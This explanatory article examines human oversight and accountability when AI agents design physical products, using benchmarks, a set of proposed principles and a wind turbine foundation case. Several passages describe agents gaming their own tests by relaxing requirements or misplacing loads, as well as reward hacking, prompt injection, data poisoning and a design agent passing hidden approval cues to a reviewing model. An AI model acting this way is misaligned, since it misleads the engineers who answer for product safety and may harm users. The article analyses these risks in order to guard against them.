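# Human oversight and accountability when AI agents design products

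## What AI agents do in product development and what oversight means

Product development turns a need into something a factory can make and people can safely use. Engineers have long used computers to draw parts and calculate loads, but AI agents can now carry out whole stretches of the work. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps by calling tools such as drawing programs, simulators or a code editor. It can take a written request, draw a part, test it in simulation and redraw it without a person touching the design.

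Human oversight is how people monitor an agent's design work, check it, and intervene or overrule it when necessary. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain how the product turned out and bear the consequences. Both ideas are established in engineering, but an agent can produce more of a design before anyone looks at it.

### From requirements to production

Developing a product such as a bicycle pedal begins with requirements, which list what the product must do and within what limits. The pedal must carry a heavy rider standing on one foot, turn freely on its axle, screw into a standard crank, and stay below a certain weight and price. In the concept stage, engineers choose the broad solution, such as a flat aluminium platform on ball bearings. In detailed design, they decide every dimension and material, and record the shape in a computer-aided design (CAD) model,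 which defines the geometry of a part.

Next, the engineer runs a finite-element simulation, which divides the axle into many small elements and calculates how forces pass from one to the next to predict stress, strain or motion. The engineer puts the rider's weight on the outer edge of the pedal, finds the highest stress in the axle and compares it with the stress at which the metal starts to bend permanently. Dividing that limit by the highest stress gives the safety factor. At a factor of 2, the axle should withstand up to twice the expected load. The engineer then tests a prototype on a rig, because the simulation covers only the loads and material data that somebody entered.

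At the approval stage, a named person weighs the evidence and releases the design for production. Once production starts, fixing a mistake means a recall instead of a new drawing. Real projects are less orderly, and the pedal often goes back to the concept stage after a failed test.

Engineers use verification to check whether a design meets its stated requirements, and validation to check whether the requirements and the design serve the real need. For example, if the requirements for a bicycle pedal don't mention that people cycle in the rain, a smooth, strong pedal can pass verification even though wet shoes slide off it. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that an AI system may miss requirements like this one, which seem too obvious to people to be worth stating.

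The word "validation" also applies to the simulation itself. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, use it to mean checking whether a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose, both on past data and under realistic conditions. If the simulation is not accurate enough, verification that relies on it is unreliable too.

### How a design agent works

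*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that illustrates the working cycle. It starts from a load case, a file that lists where the part is fixed, which forces act on it and what space it may fill. For a pedal, these would be the thread in the crank, the rider's weight and the room between shoe and road. One language model turns the load case into a step-by-step plan. Another writes the part as Python code, from which a CAD library builds the geometry, so making an axle thicker only requires changing a number in the code. A reviewing model inspects images of the result and uses calculation tools to look for loose pieces and for material outside the permitted space. A fourth model runs the finite-element simulation and reports the safety factor and the places under most stress. If a check fails, the findings go back to the planner and the code writer,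 for at most ten rounds. A round took about half a minute on average.

The models could inspect the calculated results but not change them. Berger and colleagues aimed for safety factors between 2 and 5, since a part below that range is too weak and a part above it wastes metal. With the simulation, 49 of 83 designs fell within the range, compared with 6 of 27 when the reviewers had only pictures. Most of the designs that missed in the pictures-only condition were overbuilt. The simulation therefore helped, although about four in ten designs still missed the range with it.

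Some agents have a narrower job. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that worked mainly on a stent. It reads simulation results as text and writes short files of parameter values. Building, meshing, solving and scoring run without the agent.

All these systems differ from an assistant that flags errors. An assistant might warn that a corner on the pedal axle is too sharp, but the engineer who drew the axle knows why the corner is there and decides what to do. An agent that completes a stage alone takes the requirements and returns a finished axle, and it may even choose what to calculate. In *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026), agents both posed and performed the engineering analysis of 50 objects in ten categories. Posing the problem needs more care than performing the analysis, because if an agent puts the rider's weight in the middle of the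 pedal instead of at the edge, every later calculation can be correct and the axle still too thin.

Göpfert and colleagues see the main difference in risk between systems that alert engineers to possible errors, which they expect to reduce design faults, and autonomous development, whose risks they rate as high. Their rating also depends on the product, how close the work is to production, and whether a person checks the output. A mistake in a rough concept for a pedal, for example, can do little harm.

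### What agents could do in late 2026

One benchmark mainly tests whether a structure is strong and stiff enough, and another whether a mechanism moves as it should.

Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, introduced Hephaestus-CCX, a set of 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. They chose the briefs from 466 candidates drawn from patents, supplier datasheets, standards, industrial catalogues and student competitions, and wrote numerical limits into each one. A typical brief calls for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. Its main tubes must measure 25.4 mm across, and stress in them must not exceed 246.7 megapascals. The frame near the driver's helmet may shift by at most 25 mm, and in a rollover the frame must not buckle below 1.5 times the specified load. A fixed program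 runs the finite-element analysis on the submitted CAD model and compares the results with the limits, giving no credit for similarity to a reference design.

Son and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement of its brief. After one round of feedback from the simulation, one of the 400 revised designs did. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts per brief, with increasingly detailed reports on what had failed. By the end, it had met every requirement for 9 of the 50 briefs and an average of 60.5% of requirements.

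Those nine passes reflect different kinds of fixes. One was an engineering change, in which a steel column that had failed in compression and bending became a braced box column. Three other designs had mostly correct physics from the start and had failed because a label or a mass entry was missing from the files. The strict score therefore measures both structural competence and whether the files are complete, and it probably understates structural competence. The models date from spring 2026 and are no longer the strongest.

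FunCADBench, from *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used newer ones. It covers 46 families of mechanisms, from a hinged toolbox and a nail clipper to a combination lock and a coin sorter. Each request specifies what the mechanism must do but not how to build it, so designs in the same family can need different test procedures. For example, a weight-driven alarm clock needs someone to raise the weight, while a spring-driven one needs winding. The researchers therefore fixed a template of required behaviour for each family, and a separate agent fitted it to each design by identifying the handle, the load and the points to measure. A program then ran the simulation and decided the outcome from the recorded signals. A design passed only if every required function worked and the geometry checks found no forbidden overlap between parts.

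Each model had one attempt per family, with up to three hours of working time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 32 of the 46 families, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22, Grok 4.6 19 and Kimi K3 14. Together, the four models solved 34 different families. Fable solved five of the 15 most complex families, Astra one and the other two none. Grok solved 36 of the 46 when it had up to eight attempts and access to the records of earlier attempts.

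How much help the agent received mattered as much as which model it ran on. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with less support for two of the models:

| What the agent had to work with | GPT-6 Astra, solved of 46 | Grok 4.6, solved of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Prepared tests, pass or fail only | 0 | 8 |
| Prepared tests with full diagnosis | 22 | 19 |

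Astra's zero is partly an artefact, because Astra sometimes handed in unfinished work in that setting. The other results show fairly clearly that agents tended to leave functions untested when they chose their own tests. Even a sensible test can be too short. Fable's gripper design passed a brief trial, but in the full test the workpiece tipped over after the first release and the jaws closed on nothing. Fable widened the pads and the support and lowered the permitted input force, and the gripper then held the workpiece twice in a row. Agents could also request changes to certain test settings. After a windscreen wiper failed, the agent that designed it asked for gentler motor control and a longer observation time, and got both. The required sweep and number of cycles stayed fixed, and the system logged the old values, the new values and the reason for the change.

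None of the four models completed the bicycle, which had to roll when pedalled, steer and ring its bell. In a version Astra built from the requirements alone, the steering assembly cut into the frame.

Passing either benchmark falls far short of showing that a product is ready for approval. FunCADBench simulates rigid bodies, so a pedal that spins perfectly in the simulation could still snap on the road. Zhang and colleagues note that a mechanism that works in simulation may jam in reality because of friction, manufacturing tolerances and variation in materials, and they printed only selected designs as examples. The difference between 9 of 50 and 32 of 46 doesn't measure progress over the year, because the tasks and the help provided differ too much. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a broader test with 1,301 tasks across 26 professional engineering programs, the best of seven models scored 44.7 out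 of 100. A finished design from an agent in late 2026 may well be good, but the engineer who receives it has no grounds for assuming so.

### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each step before the work continues, as when an agent proposes an axle diameter and waits. This is the human in the loop in the strict sense. A person can instead let the agent run, monitor it and keep the power to stop it, which many writers call being on the loop. Or a person can review the end result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats approving and monitoring as different in kind, because the process produces no output without the approver, while the monitor stands outside the process and corrects it. It adds that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

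Experience with coding agents hints at how easily that happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic uses the figure to argue for fewer requests, and most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so it does not prove inattention. Still, a design agent may call its tools hundreds of times for one pedal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every action in a long task "impossible by construction".

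Monitoring scales better but needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. A strange rib on the pedal body may be a mistake or the best idea in the design, and an engineer has to understand the part to tell which. Reviewing the end result interrupts the agent least, but it happens last, when rework costs the most. It also requires a record of the work, because a reviewer who sees only a safety factor of 3 cannot know where the agent placed the load.

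In practice, people combine these forms of oversight and begin before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits before handing over a task and drew up plans jointly with the agent. The value of each form depends on what it lets a person see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong number deep inside it, and someone who watches every tool call may miss the one that matters. If the agent takes an irreversible step before it asks for approval, the person has only been notified and has no control over that step.

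Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, it calls for human approval at significant checkpoints and for limits on the tools and data an agent can reach. For the pedal, sensible checkpoints would be the list of requirements, the load case and the release to production.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

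If a pedal axle breaks and a rider falls, people tend to conflate three questions in everyday speech: whose task it was to check the axle, who must explain why the company released it, and who pays.

OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes responsibility, accountability and liability. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, in legal or non-legal contexts. Accountability means that a person or organisation is expected to be able to give reasons for its decisions and, after a bad outcome, to act to bring about a better one. Liability concerns adverse legal consequences. The three may fall on different parties. For example, a junior engineer may have run the simulation, while the head of development signed the release and the manufacturer faces the claim for damages.

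An agent can take over the junior engineer's task, but Cunha and colleagues argue that accountability for a design stays with people because AI tools can be neither moral nor legal agents. In their view, this accountability covers the objectives, assumptions and intermediate decisions as well as the final output. That standard is demanding when an agent made most of the intermediate decisions in an afternoon. Göpfert and colleagues describe how accountability tends to weaken in such settings because many people share the work, come to treat bugs as inevitable, and blame the computer when a company is responsible. They add that errors become harder to trace to a user's input as the systems grow more complex and less predictable.

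A company can always name someone on the release form, but that person may not have understood the axle or had any real chance to find the fault. This matters more when the product is a stent or the foundation of a floating wind turbine. Who has to understand, check and answer for what an agent designed?

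## Eight principles proposed by researchers at Jülich in 2025

In May 2025, five researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large German research centre, proposed eight principles that answer part of this question. Göpfert and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their paper is the first to assess the risks of AI in product development and ways to reduce them. They base their argument on existing literature and report no experiments of their own.

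The principles cover physical products, with or without software. The researchers leave out pure software, although they draw on experience with AI tools in software development, and the possibility that AI threatens human survival. They deliberately choose an extreme case, a system that designs products with high autonomy. In 2025 they still described a future of largely automated engineering as science fiction. By late 2026, agents were designing toolboxes and coin sorters from written requests, with mixed success, so the extreme case is no longer so distant.

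### What can go wrong

Göpfert and colleagues expect automated systems to make many design errors at first and fewer as they improve. They also think people will probably check less as errors become rare, which can cancel the gain. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90, so 10 reach production. If a better agent makes only 20 errors, but reviewers have grown used to good work and catch only 8, then 12 reach production. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also lets more errors through. The evidence for overconfidence comes from software development, where studies found that developers overrated the security of code they had written with AI tools.

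A system can also do the work competently but misinterpret what people wanted, which is called misalignment. For example, it might miss the unstated need for a pedal to grip in the rain. A system that interprets the customer's needs correctly may still work in too narrow a context and design a product that harms other people or the environment.

Attackers can also poison the data on which a model trains, or hide instructions in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection). This might put a backdoor in the product or bias the design towards one supplier's parts. The bias would be hard to notice in a pedal, because the favoured supplier's bearings would probably work fine. Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage if it has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job needs. Göpfert and colleagues call this excessive agency. One trigger they mention is reward hacking, in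 which a system scores well on a measure without doing the work the measure stands for.

Their list of social risks is longer and ranges from job losses to the patent system. Several concern accountability, including the blurring of blame. Human engineers have a moral compass and can criticise or expose misconduct, so a company that replaces them with software may become less sensitive to unethical behaviour. Development departments already have biases, but those of a widely used AI system would be global and systematic.

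### The principles and their reasons

| Label | Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Human control | People control the overall design process |
| H2 | Human accountability | People supervise the work and answer for it |
| V1 | Explainable design | The responsible people understand the result well enough to judge its safety |
| V2 | Tested design | Thorough testing checks and extends that understanding |
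| C1 | Constrained design | The task and its requirements are narrow, and somebody checks that the design complies |
| C2 | Sandboxed systems | Design stages run separately, with limits on the information that passes between them |
| A1 | Alignment | The system follows human intentions and values, and asks when in doubt |
| A2 | Holistic design | Development and evaluation take the product's wider surroundings into account |

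Göpfert and colleagues add a call for continuous discussion of norms and best practices, which has no label of its own. (Their table of risks swaps the labels A1 and A2.)

Göpfert and colleagues justify H1 by saying that without human control the process would be out of our control, which only restates the principle. Their argument for H2 is better. People who do not answer for the outcome are more likely to neglect their supervision, partly for economic reasons. A head of development facing a delivery date will check the axle more carefully if they would also have to answer for a recall. Göpfert and colleagues also want regulation to make accountability traceable and provable, and they suggest labels for AI-engineered products.

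H1 covers only the outer process, so a company could satisfy it without anyone reading the agent's code. Cunha and colleagues set a stricter standard, expecting engineers to formulate the objectives, supervise the run, inspect the code and mathematics an agent produces, and check the results against physical laws.

V1 is the most distinctive of the eight. Nobody understands the inner workings of a large language model well enough to trust it on that basis, but Göpfert and colleagues argue that engineers can trust their own understanding of the product, whatever system produced it. Research on explainable AI tries to make algorithms transparent, and explainable design tries to do the same for the products that algorithms design. Göpfert and colleagues do not require the design process to be transparent, though they expect transparency to help. The idea is attractive for a pedal axle, because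 an engineer can calculate the stress by hand from the load and the diameter.

It is harder to apply to unfamiliar designs. *Academia x Industry* (2026) describes this difficulty in chip design. Reviewers normally trace a colleague's reasons and compare the circuit with known types, but both methods fail when an agent produces a working circuit that follows no recognisable pattern.

V2 adds tests because human reasoning is fallible. Göpfert and colleagues hold that relying on either theory or empirical evidence alone leads to errors. They also say that AI may weaken people's understanding of technology over time, and that testing would then have to compensate. This is hard to reconcile with V1, because if understanding is a condition for judging safety, good test results cannot replace much of it.

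The case for C1 is that a narrow task leaves fewer ways to go wrong and fewer openings for an attacker, and allows more targeted checks. The brief also has to be fuller than one for a human, because an AI system may not know what every engineer takes for granted. Göpfert and colleagues recommend that the engineer closely examine any feature that looks odd or serves no stated objective, since it may have a harmful second function. An example would be a hole in the pedal body that neither saves useful weight nor drains water. The researchers admit that optimizing backfires when a constraint is false or the objective is a misleading proxy.

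A trial in the aerospace industry supports the point about fuller briefs. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) had an agent prepare load data for a structural analysis at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. The agent read the company's written procedures and wrote code around its verified calculation tools. Experienced engineers had been filling gaps in those procedures from memory, so the researchers had to add the missing steps during development. The finished agent handled four irregularities in the input, including imperial units and a correction factor that appeared only in the task description, and it got all ten repeated runs right. The task involved only text and numbers, so the result is limited evidence of how well an agent would draw a part.

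### Why an agent should not set its own test

The most concrete argument in the proposal concerns C2. A failed design can later pass because somebody improves it, relaxes the requirement or changes the test. For example, a pedal axle needs a safety factor of at least 2. With the rider on the outer edge of the pedal, the highest stress is 300 megapascals. The steel starts to bend permanently at 450 megapascals, so the factor is only 1.5 and the design fails.

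An agent could make the axle about 10% thicker. Bending stress in a solid round axle falls with the cube of the diameter, so the stress would drop to 225 megapascals and the safety factor would rise to 2. The agent could instead lower the required factor to 1.5. Or it could move the rider's weight halfway towards the crank in the simulation, which would halve the leverage and therefore the stress, giving a factor of 3. Misplacing the load in this way gives the highest factor of the three options without making the axle any stronger.

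Göpfert and colleagues conclude that the system that generates a design must not cross-check its own work or change the requirements and objectives. Berger and colleagues' models and the agent that redesigned a stent partly follow this rule, since they could not alter the simulation results. MechFoundry follows it less closely, since its agents solved problems that agents had posed.

Göpfert and colleagues point out that separate stages could still influence each other through component names or through engravings on parts in the CAD model. For example, a reviewing model might read a name or engraving added by a design agent as an instruction to approve the part. This is one reason they want to restrict what passes between the stages.

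Restricting information can make it harder for an agent to improve a design, because it needs to learn why the last one failed. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4.6 solved fewer than half as many mechanisms when it learned only whether it had passed. Tests can also reveal that a requirement is wrong. Göpfert and colleagues ask for a balance between restricted information and an iterative process, but do not describe how to find it. The logged requests for new test settings in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are one workable compromise, because the required performance stayed fixed. It is unclear whether two agents count as separate if they run on the same language model and may share its blind spots.

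### The rain jacket

Göpfert and colleagues illustrate A2 with a rain jacket. Suppose the brief sets limits for waterproofing, weight and price, and leaves the coating to the agent. "Forever chemicals", fluorine compounds that repel water well and hardly break down in nature, could score best on these criteria and pass every rain test. The task was narrow and the jacket met the brief, so the design does not violate C1. A chemist could also fully understand the coating. An engineer who considers health and the environment would still reject it.

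The company could ban these chemicals in the brief. That works for this one family of substances, once somebody has thought of it, but the replacement may have its own problem. Göpfert and colleagues accept that reasonable constraints reduce the danger. They don't think constraints can replace a wider view, because lists of constraints tend to be incomplete.

Göpfert and colleagues consider a narrow task compatible with a holistic view. Human engineers also work to tight specifications, and they use common sense to recognize many limits that nobody wrote down. It is hard to assume that an AI system has similar knowledge of the world, so the researchers assign the wider assessment to the engineer and urge AI providers to work on the problem.

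The reasoning holds, but it leaves a difficult judgement to somebody who may join late in the process. An engineer who receives a finished jacket has to think to question its coating, without the reading they would have done to choose one themselves. Sandboxing can make this worse because an agent with restricted access to information is less likely to find a new health study.

A1 partly addresses this problem, because the agent could ask whether a fluorinated coating is acceptable. Göpfert and colleagues argue that even people who are close sometimes misunderstand each other, so no system will ever infer intentions perfectly and asking has to be part of the work.

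Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, tested this idea on CAD models. One language model reads the request and looks for missing or conflicting dimensions, such as an inner circle without a radius. If it finds any, it puts its questions to the user in a single message and rewrites the request with the answers. A second model then draws the part. Yuan and colleagues express the aim as a reward:

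R = −CD − λC

CD is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the surface of the drawn part lies from that of the intended one. C is the burden on the user, such as the number of rounds or the length of the exchange, and λ sets how much that burden counts. At λ = 0, questions carry no penalty and the agent can ask any number of them. At a very high λ, it does better to guess. The researchers trained the questioning model on examples of good exchanges rather than optimising this formula directly.

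Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, the system cut the mean Chamfer distance by 79.9% and the share of invalid parts from 4.8% to 0.9%. Those figures don't isolate the effect of asking questions, because Yuan and colleagues had also trained the drawing model for this task. They also assumed a user who answers every clear question correctly. More importantly for the jacket, their agent looks for gaps in the geometry, and the jacket's brief has none, so such an agent would have nothing to ask.

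### What the proposal leaves open

Göpfert and colleagues say that their considerations are theoretical and that empirical research should substantiate or refute them. Their table shows which of 18 remedies, including the eight principles, help against which of 18 risks. It rests on their own judgement, and they advise caution in using it. They mark human accountability as helping against 15 of the risks, more than any other principle, although they argue for it in only a few lines. They mark all eight principles as helping against design errors, so the table is little help to a company that can't afford to implement them all.

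The Jülich researchers hoped to start a debate, but no direct reply to their paper seems to have appeared by late 2026. Norms for AI agents in general have developed faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agreement on both principles and technical practice is strongest for the stage when developers design an agentic system. The chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially once the system is in use. These norms concern how agents are built, however, and apply only indirectly to the products they design, such as pedals and jackets.

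V1 requires "sufficient" understanding, which Göpfert and colleagues define as enough to assess safety. This definition gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to keep studying a design. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) offer a more usable standard in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They developed it for decisions about deploying the most capable AI systems but consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system.

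Barrett and colleagues require the decision-maker to show five abilities, which apply easily to the pedal. The head of development should be able to trace why the evidence supports the claim that the axle is safe, explain it in plain words, predict what happens if the steel is weaker than assumed, challenge the argument by naming a way it could fail, and say how to revise it. They suggest tests for these abilities, such as defending the argument without help from software, or responding to a plausible machine-written text that contains a logical flaw.

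Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to rely on other people's understanding, provided that the decision-maker knows what role the missing knowledge plays and can justify the trust. The decision-maker also keeps a register of everything not fully understood, noting whether the decision depends on it. For the pedal, the head of development may not need to know how the simulation software solves its equations if specialists have validated the software. But the decision does depend on where the simulated rider stood. A head of development who doesn't know this must study the simulation further, have justified trust in somebody else's knowledge of it, or not release the pedal.

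This ties the required understanding to the decision at hand, which is probably as exact as a general rule can be. But somebody who misunderstands a design may also misjudge which gaps matter. A written register at least lets an auditor object. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They devised the tests of understanding but did not try them out.

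Göpfert and colleagues also don't say who appoints the "responsible actors" they mention, or who decides how much freedom an agent gets. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) argues that this freedom should be a separate requirement, written so that people can review and test it. For the pedal, the requirement might be that the agent may vary the axle's diameter between 14 and 18 millimetres but may not change the load case. Someone then has to approve the requirement, as with any other.

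*A team of three* (Pradas Gómez, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility in a way that is hard to reconcile with H2. It places each design task in a triangle whose corners are the designer, the conventional tools and the language model, and their shares of responsibility add up to 100%. When a language model passes inputs to the right tool within an automated workflow, the split might be 50% for the model, 50% for the tools and nothing for the designer. Of 54 respondents at GKN Aerospace and the truck maker MAN, 83% viewed the triangle's usefulness positively.

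The percentages are a sensible record of who did the work. But Pradas Gómez and colleagues define responsibility as including accountability, and a CAD program can't explain a decision or pay for a recall. In the later GKN trial, reported by the same lead author, engineers review the agent's plans and sign off its outputs. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), on agents that design offshore structures, also keeps accountable engineers in charge of the last steps before approval.

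### What oversight costs

The proposal does not estimate how much work this supervision would take. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea. It draws on interviews with ten software requirements engineers in regulated industries, such as aerospace and medical devices, about AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Nine of the ten complained that the tools did not explain their output. In a telecommunications project, a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six because the team had to check everything by hand. Another engineer spent more time double-checking than the work would have taken without the tool, and three of the ten had stopped using such tools.

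Ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn can't establish a typical cost, and the tools were simpler than the agents of late 2026. Still, the interviews suggest that V1 can save money as well as cost it. The engineers most wanted an automatic link from each element of a diagram to the requirement behind it, and one expected this to save days or even weeks.

One of the two engineers in the GKN trial approved the agent's plan and then inspected the finished script and files, while the other asked the same agent for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both got the same correct output. The agent made no mistake in either session, so the comparison can't show which engineer would have caught one. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues see a possible benefit in the slower, step-by-step method, because that engineer came to understand the task along the way. They also warn that agents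 could leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role, as software engineers have begun to experience.

C1 and C2 can also make an agent less useful to a company. According to *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents reduce risk by limiting the autonomy that makes their products valuable. *Academia x Industry* notes that in chip design, looser constraints leave an agent freer to find circuits that no human engineer would have conceived, which are also the hardest for reviewers to check.

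## A floating wind turbine foundation designed by agents

Where the sea is too deep for a fixed tower, wind turbines can stand on floating hulls moored in place. The foundation must keep the turbine upright in storms, last for decades without cracks in its welds, and cost little enough for the electricity to sell. More steel usually helps with the first two but raises the cost. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, by Tianyi Yu, Chengxing Tao and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, describes a system called the AI Engineer that designs such foundations from written requirements. Its foundation for a 20-megawatt (MW) turbine received Approval in Principle from the China Classification Society. This means a panel of outside experts examined the design, while only programs judged the entries in the two benchmarks described earlier.

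### What the society approved

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks whether those ships and structures comply. The practice began in the 1760s, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London started grading the condition of ships. According to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the societies' international association, IACS, a member society must be independent of shipowners and shipbuilders. For a new ship, the society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the makers of key components, and attends the sea trials before it issues a certificate. Surveyors then return at regular intervals. The certificate means only that the ship complies with the society's own rules. IACS says that it should not be read as a warranty of safety and that the owner keeps overall responsibility.

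Approval in Principle comes much earlier. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) grants it in an early concept phase if the concept complies with the intent of the most applicable rules (*Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification*, 2023). ABS attaches conditions and lists the work still required for final class approval. DNV (2025), a Norwegian classification society, describes Approval in Principle as confirmation that a design is feasible and faces no significant technical obstacles. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* adds that the approval does not guarantee later regulatory approval. For the bicycle pedal, an equivalent would be an outside expert agreeing that the platform and bearings make a sound concept and that the first calculations are correct, before anyone has tested a prototype until it broke.

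Yu and colleagues describe the Chinese society's version similarly and say it does not cover detailed design, fabrication or offshore installation. The word "certifiable" in their title is therefore a prediction. The approval is also fairly common. Offshore Energy's *CCS awards flurry of AIPs at Marintec for homegrown ammonia/methanol engines* reports that the same society awarded dozens at a single trade fair. iMarine's *CCS Award the AIP Certificate to the "Dinghai" Deep-sea Large-Capacity Floating Wind* reports another for a floating wind platform developed by a Chinese engineering institute and a university. The AI Engineer's concept thus met a standard that human teams meet regularly. How demanding that standard is would depend on how many applications fail.

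### Four phases and a rule for trying again

In Phase I, a language model turns the owner's wishes, the wind and wave conditions at the site and the society's rules into a structured specification. Phase II produces the geometry and does most of the engineering. It takes its basic layout and dimensions from OC4, a published reference design for a floating foundation, and then decides where the material should go. An optimisation program divides the permitted space into small elements and keeps or empties each one, looking for the stiffest structure it can make from a fixed amount of material. It does so by minimising

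C = ½ UᵀKU

where U lists how far the points of the structure move under load and K describes its stiffness. A low C means that the structure deforms little. In each round, the program removes material where it does little work and puts some back where stress is high.

The system then scales the result up to fit the turbine. It leaves vertical dimensions unchanged and multiplies horizontal ones by roughly the square root of the ratio of the new power rating to the old, so going from 5 to 20 MW would roughly double them. It adjusts this factor to minimise steel per megawatt while keeping the platform's tilt to no more than 5 degrees under the rotor's full thrust. Next, a particle swarm optimiser chooses the diameter and wall thickness of each tube. It repeatedly adjusts a population of candidate designs towards the best solutions found so far, for up to 100 generations. A program called Zwind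 simulates how the wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls act together on the structure.

Phase III produces drawings and a design report, and Phase IV scores the candidate. (The paper's methods section draws the lines between phases slightly differently, but the work is the same.)

The language model chooses which tool to run next from a fixed list, and a program checks the inputs before the tool starts. The model never calculates a stress itself. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues required the same division of work for their agent at GKN Aerospace.

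After each phase, the system applies a replanning rule:

if ρ = 1 or any metric violates τ, then θ ← replan(θ, F), and the phase runs again

Here ρ is a flag that a phase sets to 1 when it needs a retry, τ stands for the thresholds, θ for the phase's settings, and F for its logs and results. For example, engineers often express strength as a utilisation ratio, the calculated load effect divided by what the rules allow, which must not exceed 1.0. If a brace has a ratio of 1.05, the phase fails, the optimiser changes the dimensions and the calculation runs again. Later phases can't start until the current one passes. The thresholds come from the classification rules, which the system doesn't write.

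The system picks each correction from a predefined set. If the mesh of small elements is distorted in one area, the system builds a finer mesh there. If a solver fails to reach an answer, the system loosens the numerical tolerance or applies the load in smaller steps. If the structure violates a physical limit, the system changes the dimensions or, when the constraints cannot all be met, goes back to choosing a layout.

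Göpfert and colleagues' rule against a design system changing its own test applies to one of these corrections, loosening the tolerance, because the solver may then stop at a less exact answer. Engineers also loosen tolerances, often harmlessly, but a utilisation of 0.99 obtained with a loose tolerance might exceed 1.0 in a stricter run. A reviewer would want to see every loosened tolerance next to the result it affected.

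### A lighter foundation than TuQiang

Yu and colleagues compare the design with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years.

| | AI Engineer | TuQiang |
|---|---|---|
| Steel per MW | 255.5 tonnes | 278 tonnes |
| Steel for the 20 MW foundation | 5,110 tonnes | 5,560 tonnes |
| Cost per kW | ¥18,197 | ¥19,800 |

Steel use and unit cost both fall by 8.1%. In the simulations, the lighter foundation stayed within its strength and fatigue limits, and its motions in an extreme sea state were comparable to TuQiang's or smaller. Its natural frequency was also far enough from the rates at which the rotor turns and the blades pass the tower to avoid resonance.

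The researchers probably derived the cost saving from the steel saving rather than estimating it independently. Multiplying TuQiang's ¥19,800 by the ratio of the two steel figures gives ¥18,197, exactly the reported cost. Scaling cost with steel is questionable for this baseline because TuQiang combines steel with concrete to save steel, as Seetao's *The world's largest single floating wind turbine empirical project has been launched* (2026) reports, and the tonnages in the comparison leave out the concrete.

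The two designs are also at different stages. According to Seetao, construction of TuQiang began in May 2026 after many scale-model tests, and it will undergo sea trials at a site where the 50-year wave is 23 metres high. The AI Engineer's foundation is a simulated concept. Detailed design tends to add steel for stiffeners and joints, so the 450-tonne advantage could shrink before construction.

The system had a head start on the 200 people it was compared with. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, and the chief engineer supplied information about the TuQiang design. Representatives of the owner provided the site data. A fair reading is that people who knew the problem very well set up an agent, and it found a promising variation on what they had already achieved. That would still be useful to a company planning its second foundation.

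### How the Automated Reviewer scores a design

The AI Engineer can generate far more candidates than a classification society could examine. Yu and colleagues therefore built the Automated Reviewer, a set of formulas that gives each candidate a sub-score from 0 to 100 in five areas and combines them into a weighted score, S. A candidate passes if S is at least 85 and every sub-score is at least 60.

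A design can do badly in one area and still pass comfortably. Take a foundation that is large, light and cheap but has a mediocre fatigue life:

| Area | Weight | Sub-score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.15 | 98 | 14.70 |
| Steel per MW | 0.30 | 95 | 28.50 |
| Unit cost | 0.25 | 95 | 23.75 |
| Ease of construction | 0.15 | 90 | 13.50 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 61 | 9.15 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **89.60** |

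With 89.6 points, the design gets the top grade, although its fatigue score is one point above the minimum.

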